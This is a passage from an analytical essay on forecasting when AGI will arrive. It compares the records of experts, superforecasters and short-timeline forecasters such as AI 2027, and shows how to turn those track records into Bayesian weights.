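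There is some evidence on how well people forecast economic outcomes, though not over decades. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites research in which human forecasts had predictive power but also systematic errors. Academic economists usually have less at stake in an AI company's success than its staff do. They may still be biased, because growth rates have stayed within a narrow band for a century, which gives economists reason to distrust forecasts that break with the past. That distrust would protect them from hype but also make them slow to recognise a real break.

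### Superforecasters

Superforecasters are the only group here whose members had to show forecasting skill to belong. They know how to start from base rates, revise in small steps and avoid overconfidence. They work mostly from public information. Few of them build AI systems, and few have careers that depend on whether AGI comes early or late.

The way superforecasters are selected also has a drawback. Tournaments mostly reward accuracy on questions that resolve within months or a year or two, when the world usually changes little. People who do well at this may have learned to expect continuity, which works on most questions but is misleading for a technology that is speeding up. Todd (2026) finds in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress the most.

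*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave the probability that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Part of their caution was therefore about whether AI would reach that level, and less of it was about what would happen next.

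AI systems now compete with superforecasters at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test whose questions are generated from public data series or taken from prediction platforms. In 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that one, built by Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already argued that such a result would mean little. Its main complaint, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, is that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, so humans and machines answered different questions and the comparison relies on a statistical correction for difficulty.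 Developers also enter many systems, so one may eventually win by luck. The company added that superforecasters were far ahead on platform questions, but Cassi AI's result has since made that argument out of date. The Institute accepts that its correction becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Even if the claim of parity is right, it covers mostly short-range questions, so an AI system's AGI date deserves the same caution as a superforecaster's. AI systems are also less varied than one might expect from their number. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers on a single question about existential risk. The researchers' answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the models'. If AI systems agree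 as closely about AGI dates, a forecaster who consults twenty of them gets far fewer than twenty independent opinions.

### The groups side by side

| Group | Evidence they hold | Forecasting skill | Knowledge of how AI advances | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab researchers | Unreleased models and internal data, some of which companies now publish (*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*) | Not a condition of membership | Direct experience of building frontier models | Company shares; people who expect AGI soon are likelier to join |
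| Academic AI researchers | Published research and public models | No known special skill; answers depend heavily on wording (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) | Strong on methods, with less experience of the largest systems | Caution inherited from the AI winters (*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*) |
| Economists | Data on jobs, growth and the adoption of technology | Human forecasts of economic outcomes have some predictive power and systematic errors (*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*) | Strong on what follows a new ability, weaker on how it arises | Little direct stake; long experience of steady growth |
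| Superforecasters | Mostly public sources | Proven, mainly on short-range geopolitical questions | Usually that of a well-read generalist | Little direct stake; a record earned by expecting continuity |

No group has every advantage. The people with the best view of the newest systems have the clearest motive to exaggerate, and those with proven forecasting skill demonstrated it on other subjects. The table doesn't show how to weigh these advantages against each other. If they led to very different forecasts, a person's job would at least be a good guide to their timeline.

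### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to ask different groups the same questions about AI. Panelists answer a new set each month and explain their reasoning in writing, and the Institute plans to run the panel until 2028. At launch, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists, 119 people working on AI policy and 60 superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the public also answered, and the Institute weighted their answers to match the American population.

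After three rounds, the Institute found no systematic differences among the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. It compared each pair of groups on every question where one answer clearly meant more AI progress than another, and only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the Institute's threshold, so a few of the differences may be real, but there is no sign that economists as a group are more sceptical or industry staff more enthusiastic.

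The result is weaker evidence about lab researchers in particular. Only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the Institute compared industry as a whole. That may be why LEAP found no divide, while Field and colleagues, who interviewed frontier-lab researchers specifically, found disagreement about explosive growth.

Superforecasters and experts also gave similar answers in 2025. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. In the April and May 2026 round, the superforecasters expected faster progress on some questions. Their median for AGI was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, on the same strict definition and the same assumption that it arrives before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median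 superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Both groups answered months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

### A question about what panelists will say

In one of LEAP's first questions, the Institute described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The Institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. It first reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as though it were the chance experts gave that scenario of happening.

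A commenter on the launch post, and the blogger titotal in a longer analysis, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster may expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that she will win the election. One panelist might answer 23% because she thinks the rapid scenario has a 23% chance of happening and that everyone will recognise it if it does. Another might be certain that it won't happen and still expect 23% of his colleagues to choose it. If a person expects a share of 23% on average, they could put the probability that a majority chooses the rapid scenario anywhere from zero to nearly 46%.

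The original summary had also dropped the "closest match" wording, which made it sound as if panelists were forecasting every detail of the scenario. The Institute corrected both the report and the post to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

LEAP's AGI question avoids the first mistake because panelists gave both a probability that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists and a year for that agreement. However, the panel may agree some time after AGI arrives. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, but expects colleagues to argue about it until 2040, should answer 2040. This delay and the strict definition may explain some of the gap between the panel's median and other forecasters' earlier dates.

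### Why a job title is a poor test

The differences within each group are much larger than the three-year gap between experts and superforecasters. In Adamczewski's reanalysis of the AI Impacts survey, a quarter of AI researchers gave less than a 1% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. In LEAP's early rounds, experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics. The top quarter gave at least 81%, and the bottom quarter gave 30% or less. The years 2039 and 2065, often quoted with the panel's median of 2050, describe a typical expert's uncertainty about the date, not the disagreement between experts.

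Superforecasters aren't all cautious either. In late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a quarter of them expected the best AI system to solve at least 60% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The median expert expected 33%. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 online poll of 103 AI researchers. About 22% thought AGI already existed, defined as performing at the level of a well-trained person across many intellectual tasks, and about 4% thought nobody could ever build it. The poll is too small to show what researchers in general believe, but it is another case where people in the same occupation disagree widely.

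LEAP could have missed a modest difference between groups, but a difference that small would matter little. An ordinary comparison of averages between groups of about 70 would find a gap of half a standard deviation statistically significant more than 80% of the time. If the gap were that large and forecasts followed a bell curve, a random member of the more optimistic group would have a more optimistic forecast than a random member of the other group only about 64% of the time. Guessing from their jobs which of the two was more optimistic would therefore be wrong more than a third of the time.

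That evidence concerns what people predict. A job could still indicate how reliable they are, but the evidence for that is thin too. Access, training and incentives usually differ by job, but they also vary a lot among people with the same job. One economist may have studied AI for years, while another may have given it only brief thought when answering a survey. A lab researcher may work on the newest model or on a product that has little to do with it. A forecaster who knows only a rival's job can use it to decide what to ask, such as which internal results a lab researcher has seen or whether a superforecaster has any scored forecasts about AI. Until those questions are answered, the forecaster's estimate of who is more likely to be right should stay near even, with a wide range around it.

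## What the forecasting records show

Several organisations and individuals have compared old forecasts about AI with what happened. The forecasts covered subjects from test results to company revenue, and most had deadlines within about three years. Some scorers had a stake in the result, and a few graded their own forecasts.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Institute scored these in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised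 the findings in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

AI improved faster than either group expected. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
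| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, but these are not independent tests. The same general improvement in language models drove every result, so anyone who underestimated it in 2022 was likely to get several wrong.

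The experts' lead disappears when all 38 questions are counted. On questions in their own fields, they were about as accurate as the superforecasters. The tournament's most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The climate questions help explain why the lead disappears. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts were further off. The experts expected faster technological change in both fields, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect optimism about technology in general.

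Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were easy for these rules because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat the trend rule. Members of the public did far worse than either group of participants.

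The Institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views about the distant future deserve trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about these risks than the others.

The Institute scored a tournament it had designed, and its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, is known for his research on superforecasters. It therefore has some interest in superforecasters doing well. The AI results are more credible because they went against that interest.

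An earlier experiment had a similar outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning experts and superforecasters both set their forecasts too low at first. By the second year, the experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

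Researchers have not always been too cautious, though. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews researchers' forecasts for 32 AI milestones, about six years after they made them in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. It judges the median forecasts "just right" overall, but warns that deciding which milestones AI has reached is hard and subjective.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, surveyed people with much shorter timelines. It recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through X and its newsletter, and asked them to predict what would happen by the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Epoch AI reviewed their forecasts after the year ended.

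| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems, where 1 is a strong human solution | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
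| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. The FrontierMath figure calls for caution, partly because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. People who answered after the announcement had a much easier question than those who answered before it.

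The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by December 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, which is far too low because revenue grew almost fivefold.

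Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, graded her own answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been too optimistic about every test except FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. She notes that this is the opposite of a common view that forecasters underrate test scores and overrate usefulness.

Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group predicted higher test scores. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the second group still expected such machines by 2040, so the survey provides little evidence about forecasters whose median is 2060.

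Epoch AI wrote the review with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, and the Project's Eli Lifland commented on it. The Project forecasts short timelines, so it had an interest in the result, but the comparison did not favor its side.

### Forecasts that AI overtook early

The LEAP panel has a shorter record than the XPT, but AI has already passed several of the panel's forecasts. One was about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%.

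The apparent five years' progress in a few weeks was measured on a set of only 15 problems, as a reader of the Institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The experts' 14% amounts to about two, so their forecast for 2026 was about three problems too low.

Another forecast concerned METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

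Todd's October 2026 comparison covers a wider range of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public did worst, underestimating progress by more than AI experts did. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, for example, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, though usually not by much. Todd says that a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

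Todd also scored his own forecasts. As a LEAP panelist in August 2025, he forecast a top FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The top score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Three of his formal forecasts fell inside his stated ranges, and the two that missed both predicted much slower progress than occurred. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

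Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he had treated test scores as if they rose by a fixed number of points. He now thinks that, at low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. A forecaster who expects two more points after AI reaches 10% will therefore expect far too little. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

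The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. Mathematicians had not yet formally validated it when Todd wrote. In November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, another Millennium problem, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. If either proof stands, the median researcher's estimate was almost three decades too late.

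Todd has a stake in this verdict. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He also chose which forecasts to compare. But the LEAP forecasts were on record before the results came in, and he acknowledges that cautious forecasters got something right too. Most of them, like Todd, expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there has been none.

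### How *AI 2027* has done

In early 2026, AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its own scenario, AI 2027, the best-known short-timeline forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates how fast reality moved relative to the scenario on each quantitative prediction. Overall, it estimates that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The group judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions, such as unreliable but useful AI agents, to be on pace.

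*AI 2027* was more accurate on some measures than on others. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, about four months later than predicted. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central projection from the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

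The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. After publishing the scenario, the group learned of a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, so it lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. Its estimate for the end of the year was then about the same as its original estimate for the start, which made progress look very slow. One of the scenario's authors said in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that the grade mostly reflected this revision. An author also suggested in a comment on the AI Futures Project's own blog that the grading was arguably too harsh for that reason. But the original starting estimate was also the group's, so the error was part of its forecast.

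In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. Faster AI progress explains only part of the rise from 65% to 75%, because the group also changed which predictions it counted. It dropped those about test scores in mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and those about computing power in late 2025, most of which had been on pace.

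The group admits other errors in the same update. In the scenario, China's government had brought the country's AI projects together and made computing power a high priority by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. The group had also expected the leading American company to be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, but doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI meets that standard. Its largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would become among the public's concerns.

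The authors have an obvious interest in a good grade, but they published their calculations, and their first headline figure was 65%, when a simple average over all the individual predictions would have given 75%. They preferred the lower figure because nearly half of those predictions were about computing power.

The pace so far is also limited evidence about when AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo calculates that AI able to replace a leading company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Those dates are months apart, while the two camps differ by decades. Both calculations also assume that the rest of the scenario will unfold at the same rate as its opening, which people with long timelines dispute.

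Another short-timeline forecast is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside review, judges three of its major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly released models would fade in importance.

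### Claims that failed

Company leaders and commentators also make dated predictions outside any tournament. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor checked a selection of those due by 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI. In 2024, Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. Taylor rated this mostly false, though AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. In 2025, Musk predicted superintelligence that year or, if not then, in 2026 "for sure".

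A much-quoted prediction by Dario Amodei is harder to grade. In March 2025, he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months and said it might be writing essentially all of it in 12 (Daring Fireball, *Claim Chowder*, 2026). Taylor judged the first part false. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that it had not come true on time even if it was charitably read as being about Anthropic alone. A year after the prediction, Daring Fireball was more lenient, saying that Amodei had mainly been too simplistic. Anthropic reported a share above 90% by November 2026, so the prediction came true late on the charitable reading, perhaps by as much as a year. Anthropic's figures cannot confirm the literal claim, which was about code everywhere.

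Sceptics also have a mixed record. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, predicted that no single system would solve more than four tasks on an agreed list by the end of 2025, and Taylor rated this prediction correct. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics of the kind that followed. Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy", but Todd counts Schmidt among the few who saw the progress coming. Taylor reports that she herself underestimated how well language models would soon handle a word puzzle.

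Taylor found mostly overestimates and Todd mostly underestimates, although they covered overlapping periods. The difference probably comes from whose forecasts they checked. Taylor collected claims that people had volunteered, and she points out that striking near-term predictions tend to come from people who expect fast progress. Many of Todd's comparisons come from surveys, which cautious people also answer. Anyone who judges the short-timeline camp by its most quoted predictions will therefore think it less accurate than it is.

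Between February and late July 2026, the forecast date for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, moved later, from February 2028 to August 2028, while the date for a more demanding kind moved earlier, from July 2033 to October 2032. The February forecasts are medians reported by Wesney (2026) in *Futures of Intelligence*, and the July forecasts come from Metaculus's own list of questions.

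A forecaster's median can move later without the original forecast having failed. Suppose someone thinks that AGI, until it arrives, has the same chance of arriving in any given month. Their median will always be the same distance away, so every six months it will move six months later. It would be more worrying if they had been confident that AGI would arrive in those six months, or if their median kept moving back by more than the time that had passed.

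### AGI dates are still untested

None of these records can show who is right about when AGI will arrive. A forecaster who underestimated test scores may have underestimated AI progress in general, which is a reason to re-examine their timeline. But some people have long timelines because they think test scores are a poor guide to general ability. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil. Someone with Erdil's view could predict every score correctly and still expect AGI decades later than Lifland does.

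The economic results do not settle this dispute either. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports him, except that revenue grew faster than even the survey's respondents expected. Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but it does not show that AI can replace them.

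According to Taylor's collection, in 2025 Matthew Barnett expected the *AI 2027* scenario to look roughly correct until around 2029, but he did not expect American economic growth to exceed 15% in any year up to then. If he is right, both camps will be able to cite those years as support, so a good grade for the scenario proves little at this stage.

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has not, their Brier scores will be 0.0081 and 0.0001, both close to perfect. The two groups' scores on this question will differ clearly only if AGI has arrived.

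Short-timeline forecasts will also be hard to score because of what they assume about deliberate slowdowns. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume there will be none, but the group settled on this only in August 2026, and before that its members made different assumptions. If governments or companies slow AI down and the predicted date passes, a grader will have to estimate when AGI would otherwise have arrived.

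Anthropic's forecast can be checked much sooner. In March 2025 it told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical of that date. If early 2027 passes without such a system, Anthropic will have been wrong, but this will count only slightly against a forecaster with a median of 2030.

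## How to turn a forecasting record into a weight

Records like these may still give a forecaster reason to trust one rival more than another. To act on this, the forecaster has to turn the hits and misses into a weight, the share of influence each side's forecast should have.

### Why start with a record

Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, considers how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can look at the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and at how many other experts agree with each. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only an expert can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. For example, ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell.

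The independence principle puts AGI forecasters in a position similar to that of novices, since neither camp may judge the other by the reasoning they dispute. But both can check past forecasts against what happened. In 2022, they could argue about how soon AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and since July 2025 they have been able to look up the answer, whatever they believe about AGI. A forecasting record is therefore the best candidate for a reason to weight the camps unequally.

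### The logarithmic score

The Brier score shows who forecast better, but the logarithmic score converts more directly into weights. It is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave that outcome 100% scores 0, one who gave it 25% scores −1.39, and one who gave it 0% scores minus infinity.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares the Brier and logarithmic scores on an imaginary football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster gave a Brazilian win 50%, a draw 30% and a loss 20%, and another gave them 55%, 45% and 0%. The Brier score ranks the first forecaster higher, even though the second gave the actual result a higher probability, because the score also depends on how each forecaster divided the remaining probability between the other two results. The logarithmic score ranks the second forecaster higher. Applied to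 a timeline, it would depend only on the probability given to the year in which AGI arrived, with no credit for probability given to nearby years.

As MacKay notes, the logarithmic score is also the only one that gives the same total whether one scores several independent events separately or together.

### The Bayesian rule

Suppose two forecasters start with equal weights, and treat each weight as the probability that this forecaster has the better model. Bayes' rule then multiplies each weight by the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one:

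new weight of *i* = *wᵢpᵢ* / (*w₁p₁* + *w₂p₂*).

Suppose two forecasters start with equal weights, and one gives an event 70% and the other 10%. If it happens, their weights become 87.5% and 12.5%. If it doesn't, each weight is multiplied by the probability that forecaster gave to it not happening, 30% or 90%, and after rescaling the weights become 25% and 75%.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, found that a market can follow the same rule. If every trader bets to maximize the long-run growth of their money, each result redistributes wealth among them exactly as Bayes' rule would redistribute weights. They also proved that the market's total logarithmic loss exceeds the best trader's by at most a fixed amount that depends on that trader's starting share of the wealth. For two forecasters who start with equal weights,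 the limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, however many questions they answer. The limit holds even if both forecasters have the wrong model, which makes the rule attractive for a subject as poorly understood as AGI.

### The four AI questions

The table applies the rule to the four AI results from the XPT, using the probabilities in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Each ratio is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

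| Result | Experts' log score | Superforecasters' log score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | −1.54 | −2.38 | 2.30 |
| MMLU | −1.39 | −2.63 | 3.47 |
| QuALITY | −0.83 | −1.60 | 2.16 |
| Olympiad gold medal | −2.45 | −3.77 | 3.74 |
| All four | −6.21 | −10.38 | 64.7 |

If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. From equal starting weights, the experts would end up with more than 98% of the total weight.

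But the four results had a common cause. If they amount to one observation, we should use a typical ratio instead of the product. The geometric mean of the four ratios is the fourth root of 64.7, or about 2.8, which gives the experts a weight of 74%.

Bayes' rule requires the probability each group gave to all four results together, but the published figures are for each result separately. If both groups had thought that an AI able to win the gold medal would certainly achieve the other three results, their joint probabilities would be 8.6% and 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. That is close enough to 2.8 to suggest that taking the fourth root is a reasonable shortcut.

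The last step is to discount the record because it comes from forecasting test scores, not AGI dates. If it is worth half as much as evidence about AGI dates, one halves the difference in log scores, which means taking the square root of the ratio. The square root of 2.8 is about 1.7, so the weights are 63% and 37%. One could instead suppose a 50% chance that the record has no bearing on AGI dates. Averaging the undiscounted weight of 74% with an equal weight of 50% gives 62%, almost the same result.

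The next table shows the experts' weight under other discounts.

| The four results count as | No transfer discount | Worth half | Worth a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 98% | 89% | 74% |
| Two observations | 89% | 74% | 63% |
| One observation | 74% | 63% | 56% |

The forecasts are the same in every cell, so only the discounts change the result. By choosing the discounts, someone can get 98% from this record if they want to ignore the superforecasters, or 56% if they want to treat the groups as equals. The bottom row seems most reasonable, because it is hard to name a second, separate cause of the four results.

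Even then, the 63% weight applies to the experts' 2022 forecasts, not to today's short-timeline camp. The experts were the more bullish group in 2022, but by 2026 the superforecasters on the LEAP panel had a slightly earlier median for AGI than the experts.

### Choosing the questions afterwards

The tournament's organisers wrote the questions in 2022, but anyone who now picks these four out of the 38 that have resolved already knows that AI did well on all of them. Picking questions with that knowledge is a mistake because, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows, even the most skilful forecasters can look bad when judged only on cases with extreme outcomes.

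Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 independent breakthroughs a 10% chance, another gives each a 40% chance, and two happen. The two that happened favor the second forecaster by 16 to 1, but all 20 together favor the first by about 92 to 1. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who expect people to check only the extreme cases have an incentive to exaggerate. It recommends grouping forecasts by stated probability instead of by outcome. For example, one would collect all the events to which a forecaster gave about a 10% chance and check whether about a tenth of them happened.

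A fairer XPT calculation would at least include the other indicators of AI progress among the resolved questions. The two groups scored almost equally across all 38 questions, so a weight based on the full set would be close to 50%. The AI questions are the closest to AGI, which is a good reason to use only them, but it should be a reason one would have accepted before seeing the results.

Forecasters can also improve their records by choosing what to forecast. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) suggests scoring people who skip a question as though they had given the community's median. Fan (2026), in *Regulating Strategic Track-Record Building*, uses mathematical models to argue that experts can sway a novice through the records they choose to build, even if the novice sees the whole record. Fan concludes that only institutional rules can prevent this.

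### Groups, luck and famous successes

The XPT figures describe groups, and averaging forecasts improves a group's score. If one person gives an event 2% and another gives it 40%, their average forecast of 21% earns a log score of −1.56 when the event happens. Their separate scores average −2.41, the score for a 9% forecast. If the XPT figures are based on averaged forecasts, they make the group with more internal disagreement look more accurate. They also reveal little about any one member, so a superforecaster who gave the gold medal 30% should not get less weight because colleagues gave it 1%.

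Individual records avoid this problem but are often too short. MacKay considers questions whose true probability is about 50%. After 100 such questions, a forecaster who is always off by ten percentage points has a 16% chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities. After 400, the chance is 2%.

Looking for the winner of a large tournament is even riskier. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The best contestants never won, and the winner was most likely to rank around 100th in true accuracy. The best contestants made almost identical forecasts and got almost identical scores, while a few of the many less accurate ones beat them by luck. The effect weakened when Aldous assumed that even the best contestants made sizeable errors, as AI forecasters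 surely do. Comparing two contestants worked better, since one whose typical error was five percentage points smaller won about three times in four. A forecaster should therefore choose which rivals to compare before looking at their scores.

People often treat someone as a camp's leading voice because they called a surprising development early. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that correctly predicting a rare, extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose 900 forecasters weigh all the evidence and 5% of them predict a breakthrough, while another 100 go by intuition and 60% of them predict it. If the breakthrough comes, 60 of the 105 people who called it were going by intuition, although only a tenth of all the forecasters were. According to the paper's abstract, data from two laboratory experiments and from professional forecasters fit this pattern.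 People who foresaw recent AI progress may have been more than lucky, and their other forecasts, including the ones nobody quotes, would help to show whether they were.

### Old records and new opinions

The XPT forecasts date from 2022, and many of the people who made them have since changed their minds. A bad score is evidence against the model that produced it, so a forecaster who has replaced that model should lose less weight. But anyone can claim to have improved their model after seeing the results, and only new forecasts can properly test that claim. In Jacob Steinhardt's experiment, machine learning researchers passed that test within a year, while superforecasters did not.

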